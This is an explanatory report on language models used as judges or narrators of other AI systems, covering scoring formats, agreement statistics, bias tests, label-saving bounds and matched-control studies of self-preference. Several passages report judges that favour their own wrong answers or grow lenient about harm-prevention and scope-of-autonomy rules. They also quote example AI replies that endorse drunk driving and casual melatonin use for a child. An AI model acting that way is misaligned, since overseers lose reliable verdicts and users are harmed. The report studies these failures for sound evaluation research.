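# Language models that judge or narrate AI systems, and how to measure them by the same tests

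## How language models came to judge and describe other models

A judge model is a language model that scores, ranks or checks the outputs of AI systems, which are usually language models too. Language models, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to text. A researcher gives the judge model a prompt containing a question, one or more answers and grading instructions. The judge model writes which answer is better, or how good an answer is, usually with a few lines of explanation. Developers use these verdicts to compare models and to train them.

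Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the procedure as

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the thing being evaluated, C is its context (mostly the grading instructions), ⊕ joins the two into a single input, P is the language model, and E is the resulting evaluation, which may be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. The formula is not specific to judging. The same model can write an answer and then grade it, and much of the difficulty with judge models stems from this.

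### Why use a model as a judge

A program can grade many test questions, for example by checking a model's multiple-choice answers or testing the code it writes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a task that can't be graded this way, which is to write a travel blog post about Hawaii. There are too many possible good posts, and they have little in common. Older automatic measures, such as BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries, count the words that an answer shares with a reference text. Gu and colleagues note that these measures do poorly on stories and instructional texts because they capture little beyond this overlap.

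People can grade open-ended answers, but the work is slow and expensive. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an extreme case built at OpenAI, tests whether AI agents (models that write and run code on their own over many steps) can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. A human expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, which is hardly practical for a developer who wants to test many versions of a model. A judge model built on OpenAI's o3-mini graded an attempt for about $66 in computing fees.

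Zheng and colleagues also cite a judge model's explanations of its verdicts as an advantage. This claim deserves more caution, because an explanation is more text from the same model and may not describe how the model reached its verdict.

### Three formats, one example

One example in Zheng and colleagues is a three-part question: what is the central dogma of molecular biology, what processes does it involve, and who named it? A good short answer is roughly that cells transcribe DNA into RNA and translate RNA into proteins, that these processes are called transcription and translation, and that Francis Crick coined the term "central dogma" in 1958. The researchers also made a padded version, which lists the processes twice, the first time in other words, but is otherwise identical.

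In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge model sees two answers and picks one or declares a tie. Given a short answer and a padded one, GPT-4 picked the short answer, while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 picked the padded one and praised its thoroughness. Across 23 padded answers of this kind, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed this test 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 failed it 8.7% of the time. The order of the answers also affects the verdict. When each judge saw two very similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%. A common remedy is to run every comparison twice and count a win only if the same answer wins in both positions. The number of comparisons also grows faster than the number of models, since six models make 15 pairs and 60 models make 1,770.

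In *direct scoring*, the judge model sees one answer and gives it a number, for instance from 1 to 10. This takes one call per answer, no matter how many models are in the test. But the judge might give both the short answer above and the padded one a 9, and a 9 from one judge model may not mean the same as a 9 from its successor.

In *rubric-based grading*, someone writes a list of yes-or-no items in advance, and the judge model ticks those the answer satisfies. A rubric for this question could include items on whether the answer describes the path from DNA through RNA to protein, names both processes, and credits Crick. Both versions would score three out of three. The padding that decided the pairwise comparison has no effect unless the rubric includes an item about repetition. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*,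 describe this format as increasingly popular. It is appealing because a person can check a single tick much more easily than a score of 9 out of 10. PaperBench uses the format on a large scale, with rubrics that contain 8,316 weighted pass-or-fail items. An attempt's score is the weighted share of items it passes.

### Oracle labels

To check whether a judge model is right, a researcher needs an *oracle label*, a verdict from another source that the study takes as correct. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write this label as a function G(x, A, B), which equals 1 if answer A to question x is truly better than answer B, and 0 otherwise.

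Another example from Zheng and colleagues shows how simple arithmetic can expose a judge's error. GPT-4 judged two assistants' answers to a problem about the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. One assistant answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 declared $295 correct and produced a faulty sum to support it. When the researchers gave it the question without the two answers, it reached the right total, $280, so the wrong answers in the prompt had misled it. The researchers then tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders, for 20 trials in all. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of them. When they first had GPT-4 solve each question alone and then put that solution into the grading prompt, the failures fell to 3.

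Essays and advice can't be checked by calculation, so their labels have to come from people or from other models. A panel of three outside models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) labelled part of the data that Roytburg and colleagues reanalyse, with at least two of the three agreeing on each label. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) treats the judge model's score as a cheap substitute for an oracle that costs 16 times as much. In its main experiment, on 4,961 prompts, the oracle was itself a language model, GPT-5. Oracle labels therefore count as correct because the study defines them that way. If the panel and the judge model both overrate long answers, comparing the judge's scores with the panel's labels will not reveal it.

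Pombal and colleagues observe that people use judge models because a ground truth is typically missing. The cleanest studies of judge models therefore use mathematics, code and instructions that a program can check, where nobody strictly needs a judge model. We can't always safely infer that their results apply to essays or medical advice.

### Judging and narrating, others and oneself

Language models also describe the state or behaviour of AI systems without grading them. A model that does this is a *narrator*. An oracle label can confirm or contradict a judge model's verdict, but a narrator's description can mislead through emphasis or omission even when every sentence in it is true.

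*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (Bronder, 2026) uses a text-adventure game that separates judging from narrating unusually well. One model (GLM-5.2) plays and must eventually declare its quest either complete or impossible. The game engine, an ordinary program, tracks the true state of the game and scores that declaration, so no model acts as a judge. Another model (Haiku 4.5) narrates, turning each change in the game into the text that the player reads. Bronder withheld the solution from the narrator so that its wording could not give the solution away. The player still learns about the game through the narrator, yet Bronder points out that research on biased judges does not count the narrator as part of the measuring instrument.

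Both roles can face outwards or inwards, which gives four cases.

*Judging others* is the ordinary one: GPT-4 compares an answer by one chatbot with an answer by another.

Language models judge their own outputs for several purposes. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, lists benchmarking, reward modelling (a model scores outputs so that training can reinforce the good ones), constitutional AI (a model criticises its own drafts against written principles) and self-refinement (a model revises its work using its own comments).

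OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* is an early example of *narrating others*. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what each of the 307,200 neurons (small computing units) in the older model GPT-2 responds to.

*Narrating oneself* includes a chatbot's account of why it gave an answer, as well as more technical methods. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how Anthropic trained Claude to turn its own activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output, into readable text. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses a notation that fits both kinds of narration, in which an explainer model produces explanations of a target model. When a model narrates itself, the explainer and the target are the same model.

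One model can hold several of these roles in a single study. GPT-4 wrote explanations of GPT-2's neurons and then scored them, so it was both the narrator and the judge of its own narration. In this report, the *host model* is the model that judges or narrates in a given evaluation, and the *contestants* are the models whose outputs are evaluated. "Host model" is not an established term. A host model can also be a contestant, as it was in the study that made the method standard.

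### MT-Bench and the first figures

In March 2023 the Vicuna Team (2023) released a small chatbot, Vicuna-13B, and announced that it reached more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, as graded by GPT-4. In a note on the claim, the team called the grading a "fun and non-scientific evaluation" and asked for more rigorous work.

Zheng and colleagues supplied it about three months later. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that include writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. Six models answered: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. Judge models graded the answers, and so did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. The researchers also sampled 3,000 of about 30,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply.

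They defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges, one of each type, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. The figures below are for GPT-4 in the pairwise format, and those for MT-Bench concern the first question of each pair.

| Who agrees with whom | With ties (chance: 33%) | Without ties (chance: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and human graders, MT-Bench | 66% | 85% |
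| Human graders with each other, MT-Bench | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and visitors, Chatbot Arena | 64% | 87% |

GPT-4 thus agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. This result is real, and it made judge models respectable, but the right-hand column makes the method look somewhat better than it is. It leaves out ties, and the researchers counted a tie whenever GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. That leaves 859 of 1,343 votes for GPT-4 and the human graders on MT-Bench. Agreement also rose from about 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, and the models compared ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B. For two close versions of the same model, agreement should be nearer 70%. Finally, the table measures agreement with human preferences, and people can prefer a wrong answer.

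The same study contains the first estimates of *self-preference* (which it called self-enhancement bias), a judge model's tendency to rate its own outputs above those of others. The researchers compared each model's win rate under a judge model with its win rate under human graders. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. However, GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models, and there was little data. The researchers wrote that their study "cannot determine whether the models exhibit a self-enhancement bias". They added that a controlled test is hard because it is difficult to rewrite one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality. The 10% and 25% figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are long out of date and later studies with better controls found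 that much of the apparent self-preference, though not all, has other causes.

The method kept spreading despite this caution. Pombal and colleagues call it the de facto approach to evaluating the outputs of language models, and the models being judged now include systems far stronger than any that Zheng and colleagues tested.

### Three questions

The agreement figures favour using language models to evaluate AI systems, at least when human preference is the standard and the systems being compared are not too close in quality. They do not establish how well models judge work that is too hard for people to check.

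GPT-4 was both a judge and a contestant on MT-Bench, so it graded its own answers and could have favored them. But a model might also have information about itself that no outsider has, which would be a reason to use its self-evaluations.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) cites an argument by Chehbouni and colleagues that enthusiasm for judge models has outpaced scrutiny of their validity. As one example of such scrutiny, Starace and colleagues built a separate test for PaperBench, JudgeEval, which compares a judge model's verdicts with those of human experts. Their o3-mini judge reached an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.49. (F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that are right with the share of true passes that it finds.) That is a respectable score for a judge, but it does not accompany the published scores of the models being graded.

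## The argument for letting models evaluate, and its limits

The usual case for judge models has four premises:

1. AI developers need more evaluation than people can supply.
2. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a model can judge work that it could not have done itself.
3. Judge models agree with people often enough to stand in for them.
4. A small sample of human labels is enough to measure and correct the errors that remain.

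If all four premises hold, models can do nearly all of the evaluating, and people need to label only a small sample. The premise about scale is the most secure. The other three hold only under conditions that tend to fail for the newest and strongest models.

### Scale

Scoring a model continuously during training requires far more verdicts than people can give. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds that human graders disagree with each other, which makes their evaluations hard to reproduce. *EuroExec* (2026) is a benchmark of decisions that European executives face, and its researchers consider human evaluation the best way to assess open-ended work. Even so, they expect that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that losing access to their experts will make it infeasible to test newer models.

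For *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues collected 3,600 expert labels to grade six models on 200 questions. Grading a seventh model would take 600 more. All this shows that people cannot do all the evaluating, but not that models can do it well.

### Checking and producing

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing one. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but confirming the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. Similarly, if code comes with a good set of tests, running them is easier than writing the code.

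Many questions have no such shortcut. One finance question in Krumdick and colleagues is how a two-year telephone lease starting on 1 April 2023 affects the customer's accounts for that year. The customer pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 a year later and $9,000 at the end. The total of $21,000 is spread evenly at $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875. The customer has paid $3,000 of this and must record the other $4,875 as owed. A judge model can't tell that the answer "$3,000" is wrong without applying the accounting rule and doing the calculation, which is the same work as answering the question.

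Krumdick and colleagues tested what happens when a judge can't do that work. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered them, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which are now old. Experts marked the answers, so the researchers knew which questions each model could handle. Five of the six models then served as judges. The measure of agreement was Cohen's κ, which discounts the matches that two graders would reach by chance:

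κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts and p_e is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Without a correct reference answer in the prompt, the judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions that the judges could answer themselves. When GPT-4o used its own answers as the reference, its κ for picking the correct one of two answers dropped from 0.86 to 0.16 on questions it could not answer. The judges also relied heavily on whatever reference they had. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, κ was 0.69 with an expert's reference, 0.46 with none, and 0.21 with a reference that people had edited to be wrong. This matters in practice because MT-Bench supplies references that GPT-4 wrote, and the researchers found that 15 of the 40 they checked were incorrect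 or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

Giving the judge an expert's reference answer largely solves the problem. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better with a reference than GPT-4o could without one. Writing and verifying a finance question with its reference took about an hour, but the reference can be reused for every model tested on that question, so the human labour per verdict can still be small. A current judge would presumably answer more of the 200 questions unaided. However, developers need hard questions to tell their newest models apart, and a judge is least likely to be able to answer those.

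### Agreement with people

Some recent agreement figures are higher than GPT-4's 85% on MT-Bench. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for second-language teaching, the best judge (DeepSeek V3.2) matched human graders on 91.1% of verdicts. Its κ was a good but less impressive 0.746, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 65% agreement.

A judge can have high raw agreement with people and still be useless. If 95 of 100 answers are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time and catches none of the five bad answers. Google recommends agreement measures that correct for chance for this reason, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*.

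Agreement also varies a good deal by subject. *FrontierFinance* (2026) tested agents built on models such as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on long financial tasks. The judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.20 with human experts' scores. A detailed rubric raised the correlation to 0.62, but the judge still overrated the models' work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) had three models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. A language model's grades diverged substantially from the human examiners' grades.

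A more basic problem is that a judge's agreement rate is weak evidence of whether it will rank models correctly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove this with an extreme case, which the following numbers illustrate. A judge model answers 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the answer key, so it would give itself 100. Contestants A and B both get the same 84 right, and A gets 6 more right while B gets 11 more. On the 16 questions where the key is wrong, a contestant scores a point only by being wrong too. So A, with 90 correct answers, scores 84 + 10 = 94, while B, with 95, scores 84 + 5 = 89, and the better contestant is ranked second.

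The effect persists in real models, though they don't nest so neatly. When the researchers used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on the multiple-choice test MMLU, to rank the ten leading models of July 2024, the order differed strongly from the true one. They also show that a judge with agreement rate r can misstate a contestant's score by as much as 1 − r in either direction. The judge is therefore certain to order two contestants correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), or 30 percentage points at 85% agreement.

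That is the worst case, but judges can also do much better than their agreement rate suggests. In another test by Dorner and colleagues, a judge that was right only 60% of the time but erred at random preserved the ranking almost perfectly. Random errors affect all the ranked models equally and average out over many questions, but judge models also make quite a few systematic errors, which don't average out. Some of these, such as self-preference, depend on who wrote the answer, but many do not.

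### Layout, length and long lists of rules

Researchers usually test judge models for biases they already suspect. *Auditing the Judge*, a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, instead starts from cases where people and judge models disagree and searches them for features that might explain the judges' choices. Then, in cases where the two agree, it changes an answer to add or remove a feature and counts how often the judge's verdict flips.

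EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* gives the main figures from the preprint, which drew on 1,830 disagreements in five public datasets. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed the verdict in 28.6% of cases on average across the judges, and in 39.4% for GPT-4o. Other rewrites had lower average reversal rates: 19.6% for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for technical jargon and 7.9% for a narrative structure. In a separate test, changing an answer's length reversed GPT-4o's verdict 36.6% of the time. Some reversals may be reasonable, since a list can make an answer clearer, but if a change of layout reverses more than a third of a judge's verdicts, the judge is measuring layout to a considerable degree. A statistical correction that needs no retraining undid about 31.8% of the shifts the researchers attribute to bias.

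Stronger judges do better on at least some of these tests. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges and found that the small Qwen3-1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. The much more capable MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7%.

A different error appears when a judge has to apply many rules at once. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested six judge models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 500 conversations. The rules were a simplified version of the 57 in OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the reply broke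 the rule against giving regulated advice when shown only that rule, but found no violations when shown all 57.

The researchers code a violation as 1, "unsure" as ½ and no violation as 0. Breaking one rule breaks the ruleset, so the verdict on a whole ruleset C should equal the highest verdict on any single rule c in it. For a conversation s, they count a judge as inconsistent if

Y_C(s) ≠ max Y_c(s)

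where the judge gives each single-rule verdict Y_c(s) in a separate call. Inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. The judges were not failing to add up their own verdicts. When they had to list a verdict on every rule before giving the overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched the list. The verdicts on the individual rules had changed, and nearly always towards leniency. Many of the large changes concerned matters of style, such as being warm or concise, but the judges also became more lenient about rules on preventing imminent harm and on acting within an agreed scope of autonomy. In another of the cases that Liao and colleagues publish, an AI urges someone who is "a bit buzzed" to take the wheel from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B called this a violation when it saw only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, and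 no violation when it saw the full set.

The rise in inconsistency from two rules to 57 probably overstates how much the judges' standards shift. With 57 separate calls, a single false alarm is enough to produce an inconsistency. If each call had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 44% of perfectly acceptable conversations would have at least one. The study also has no oracle labels, so it can't show whether the strict verdict or the lenient one is right. But this arithmetic doesn't explain the leniency on individual rules, and that leniency means a developer can change a safety score by changing how many rules go into the prompt.

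Telling the judge to be more careful does not reliably make it more consistent. Requiring a verdict on each rule first reduced inconsistency in three judges and increased it in two, compared with a plain prompt. Training a judge to be consistent and rewriting the rules to make their interactions explicit both helped substantially.

### How much a human-labelled sample can correct

Suppose a judge model passes 80% of a contestant's answers on a very large set of questions. People then label a random sample of 1,000 answers, and on these the judge passes 8 percentage points more than people do. Subtracting the 8 points gives a corrected score of 72%. Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference*. The corrected score is right on average however bad the judge is, so the premise that a sample can remove a judge's bias is true. But the 8 points are an estimate from 1,000 labels,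 and a poor judge makes this estimate imprecise. This leaves open how many labels the judge saves.

Dorner and colleagues answer this under the following assumptions:

- Every answer has a true score s of 1 (right) or 0 (wrong), and the judge also gives it a 1 or a 0, written s̃.
- Human labels show the true score, and people label a random sample of n answers. Judge verdicts are nearly free.
- The correction method must be right on average, and it knows nothing in advance about where the judge errs.
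- The judge's verdicts match the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the contestant's answers are right.

Let ρ be the correlation between s and s̃. With unlimited judge verdicts, the best mix of labels and verdicts estimates the contestant's score with variance

(1 − ρ²) × Var(s) / n

Labels alone give an estimate with variance Var(s) / n. Adding the judge therefore makes n labels as informative as n / (1 − ρ²) labels alone, and the researchers prove that no other method meeting the assumptions does better. Their main theorem is that ρ² is at most ½ when the judge is no more accurate than the contestant. Such a judge can save at most half of the human labels.

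Counting errors shows why. Suppose a contestant gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and 100 wrong. A judge that is no more accurate makes at least 100 errors. If it catches 70 of the wrong answers, it misses 30, so at least 70 of its errors must be false alarms about right answers. However many wrong answers the judge catches, it raises at least as many false alarms, so at least half of its "wrong" verdicts are mistaken. When the correlation is positive, ρ² can't exceed the share of "wrong" verdicts that are correct, so it is at most ½. Dorner and colleagues derive the bound with calculus, which also covers negative correlations. They write ρ² as a function of the judge's accuracy, the contestant's lead over the judge and the share of wrong answers that the judge catches, then check every point where a maximum could lie. The value ½ is a limit that ρ² approaches only when judge and contestant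 are both nearly perfect.

The table applies the formulas to an evaluation that would need 1,000 human labels without a judge. In the second and third rows, the contestant is right 90% of the time and the judge's verdicts match the truth 85% of the time.

| Judge | Human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| Catches 70% of the wrong answers | 812 |
| Catches all of the wrong answers | 667 |
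| Any judge no more accurate than the contestant | at least 500 |
| Any judge with half as many errors as the contestant | at least 250 |
| Any judge with a tenth as many errors | at least 50 |

The last two rows use an extension of the theorem. If the judge makes at least ε times as many errors as the contestant, with ε between 0 and 1, using the judge reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. A small sample of labels can therefore be enough when a strong model judges a much weaker one, but not when a developer's newest model is better than any available judge.

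A model that judges itself meets the theorem's condition wherever judging an answer is as hard as producing it, because it is then no more accurate as a judge than it was when answering. It can save at most half of the labels, and it may save none. If it uses its own answers as the answer key, it passes every one of them, so its verdicts carry no information and all 1,000 labels are still needed. The condition can fail to hold if the model judges with help it lacked when answering, such as an expert's reference answer or a set of tests.

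In practice, the savings are often smaller than the theorem permits. The researchers had leading 2024 models judge each other and some weaker models on MMLU. Right-or-wrong verdicts never more than doubled the value of each label, except when the judges graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B. The gain from GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench also stayed below a factor of two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of right-or-wrong verdicts helped somewhat, but didn't raise the gain above a factor of two when the model being judged was as strong as the judge.

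A developer can save more labeling by asking a narrower question. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) considers whether an update has made a model worse. Answers on which the old and new versions agree can't change the result, so people label only some of the answers on which they differ, and a judge model helps choose which. A bad judge wastes labels, but the statistical guarantee still holds.

Another way to save labels is to reuse a correction. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a study from the National University of Singapore, 14 language models judged feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. A correction based on human labels for the feedback of five models reduced the largest error to 1.2%, compared with 14.8% for a majority vote of the judges. The labelling took about 200 hours of human work, which is small only compared with labelling everything. Reusing the correction on a new model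 also assumes that the judges err on it much as they did on the five. Dorner and colleagues refuse to make this assumption because a judge's bias can differ widely between the models it judges.

### Validity, and the errors of human graders

The discussion so far treats the judge as an imperfect instrument whose errors can in principle be measured. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) doubt that the measurements will stay valid once developers rely on them. They work in information retrieval, a field that includes search engines. Human assessors in that field have traditionally decided whether a document is relevant to a query.

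Dietz and colleagues are mainly concerned about circularity. If a search engine uses a language model to rank its results and an evaluator uses the same model to grade that ranking, the grade will be high even if people find the results mediocre. Dietz and colleagues cite studies in which using a judge model inside a search engine improved the results by human standards, but the same judge can't measure how large the improvement is.

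They also object that researchers validate judges on existing systems and then use them on new ones. A judge may agree with people about last year's search engines but fail on one that works differently, and only new human labels would reveal the failure. This is a serious objection to any claim that a judge has been permanently validated. It also fits the theorem, which is least helpful for systems that are better than the judge. Another concern is that variety is lost when one model's opinion replaces those of many assessors.

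Defenders of judge models can reply that human graders also err, and the evidence supports them. In the study by Krumdick and colleagues, only 54% of the answers received the same definite verdict in all three labels, even though the questions were meant to have unambiguous answers and the graders of the finance questions were professionals with references. The researchers dropped 14% of the answers as too ambiguous. Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, tested people and models for the same biases. Fake references and rich formatting swayed both, according to the review of the evidence in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). Training judges on human verdicts doesn't remove the problem, because the judges inherit the labels' inconsistencies, according to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025).

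This reply refutes the view that a human verdict is automatically an oracle label. It is a much weaker answer to the charge of circularity, because human errors don't make it harmless for a search engine and its evaluator to share a different error. It also doesn't support the premise about small samples. Dorner and colleagues point out that their theorem applies to any cheap grader, including poorly instructed crowdworkers. If the crowdworkers' majority verdict is less accurate than the system being evaluated, using it can also save at most half of the expert labels.

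## What self-preference is and how much of it survives controls

Suppose a judge model compares its own answers with a contestant's and votes for itself 75% of the time. This alone does not show bias, because its answers may deserve to win that often. The judge may also be unable to tell which answers are right, so many of its votes are close to guesses and some favor its own wrong answers. To find self-preference in the sense that matters for evaluation, a researcher has to subtract the share of self-votes that better answers and poor judging would explain.

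### Merit, incompetence and bias

Roytburg and colleagues express this with four averages. Let s be the probability that the judge votes for its own answer to a question over the contestant's.

- SP, the self-preference score, is the average of s over all questions.
- Acc, the judge's accuracy, is the share of questions on which the oracle label favours the judge's answer. It is the win rate that the judge deserves.
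- LSP, legitimate self-preference, is the average of s over the questions on which the judge's answer is better.
- ILSP, illegitimate self-preference, is the average of s over the questions on which the judge's answer is worse.

The judge's answer is either better or worse on each question, so SP is a weighted average of LSP and ILSP:

SP = Acc · LSP + (1 − Acc) · ILSP

Bias is the gap between the win rate that the judge gives itself and the one it deserves, SP − Acc. Substituting the formula for SP and collecting the terms in Acc gives

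Bias = (1 − Acc) · ILSP − Acc · (1 − LSP)

The judge gains (1 − Acc) · ILSP by voting for its own answers when they are worse and loses Acc · (1 − LSP) by voting against them when they are better.

If Acc = 0.70, LSP = 0.90 and ILSP = 0.40, the judge's answer is better on 70 of 100 questions, and it votes for its own answer on 63 of those 70. It also votes for its own answer on 12 of the 30 questions where that answer is worse. SP is therefore 0.75. The bias is 0.05 because the judge gives itself 12 undeserved votes and withholds 7 deserved ones, a net 5 votes in 100.

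A judge can have zero bias and still judge badly, because wrong votes for itself and wrong votes against itself cancel out. If it voted for itself on 56 of the 70 questions and 14 of the 30, SP would equal Acc, but 28 of its 100 verdicts would be wrong. A judge that tosses a coin has a bias of 0.50 − Acc, so it appears to favor itself strongly if its own answers are poor and to underrate itself if they are good.

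ILSP avoids this problem because it counts only votes for worse answers. But an ILSP of 0.40 isn't all bias either. The judge failed on those 30 questions, so they are probably hard for it, and it might vote for any model's wrong answer fairly often. A *matched control* tests this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's equally wrong answer and having the judge vote again. If the judge votes for the other model's wrong answer 34% of the time, the excess for its own is 0.40 − 0.34 = 0.06. Over the 30 questions, that is about two of the 75 votes the judge gave itself.

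### Checkable tasks

The early estimates from MT-Bench could not separate the merit of a judge's own answers from other reasons for preferring them, because tasks such as writing a travel blog post have no answer key. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks that do have one, namely the 500 mathematics problems of MATH500, 1,000 MMLU questions, and the short Python exercises of MBPP+. Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

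Judges that were better at a task also voted for their own answers more often, with correlations of about 0.8 on all three tests. Most of this self-preference was justified by the quality of their answers. On mathematics problems that only one of the two models had solved, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B were correct about 97% of the time when they voted for their own answers.

When judges had answered incorrectly, the strongest ones were more likely than weaker ones to prefer their own answers. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU when it was wrong and the other model was right. Chen, Wei and colleagues consider this a safety problem because a more capable overseer would be more likely to dismiss corrections.

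The 86% is an unweighted average over seven contestants. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer 53% of the time against GPT-4o, 50% against Mistral Small, and 100% against each of the other five. Those five presumably beat it on very few problems, so a small number of cases accounts for most of the average. The study also has no matched control, so it can't show whether Qwen2.5-72B would have accepted the same mistakes from another model.

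### Outside judges

For tasks without an answer key, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the three-model panel described earlier for its oracle labels. The test items were 500 each from AlpacaEval (general requests to a chatbot), a German-to-English translation set, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The paper's DBG score is the win rate a judge gives itself minus the win rate the panel gives that judge. This is the bias formula with Acc taken from the panel.

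On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B, while the panel gave it 54.5%, so by the panel's standard Qwen slightly underrated itself. Without the panel's figure, Qwen would seem to show mild self-preference, because Llama gave it only 50.0%.

The panel is a rough standard. It picked the same winner as human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs of answers, and its win rates differed from theirs by 3 percentage points. Several of the study's DBG scores are smaller than that difference.

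Chen, Wang and colleagues also report that self-preference shrinks as models grow, and they recommend larger models as judges. Against Llama-3.1-70B, the DBG score was 41.7% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1% for Qwen2.5-14B. Larger judges are more accurate, so the recommendation may well be right, but these scores are poor evidence that larger judges are less biased. If the panel gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a win rate of about 8%, a judge choosing at random would score about 42% without favouring either model.

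### Matched controls

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier sets of experiments, including those of both Chen teams, and added the missing control. They used nine datasets, 16 models and 37,448 pairs of answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a question on which the judge's answer is worse than the contestant's.
2. Find other models whose answers to that question are also worse than the contestant's.
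3. Have the judge compare each of these answers with the contestant's, in both orders, and average the probability that it votes for the worse one.
4. Subtract this average from the probability that the judge votes for its own worse answer.

For judge J, contestant R and another model K, the difference on question x is

Δs(x) = s(x, o_J, o_R) − s(x, o_K, o_R)

where o is a model's answer and s is the probability that the judge votes for the first of the two answers. A paired t-test then checks whether the average difference is above zero. The researchers compare the judge to a student who could not answer an exam question and now meets it as multiple choice. Such a student may guess or go by surface features, whoever wrote the options.

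The table gives nine of their 54 combinations of judge and task. The control column is the raw rate minus the excess.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Excess (points) | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shrinks to nothing** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 | 145 |
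| Gemma-2-27B, MATH500 | 42.7% | 41.3% | 1.4 | 99 |
| **Survives** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 | 324 |
| **Turns negative** | | | | |
| GPT-4, CNN news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |
| GPT-4, XSum news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |
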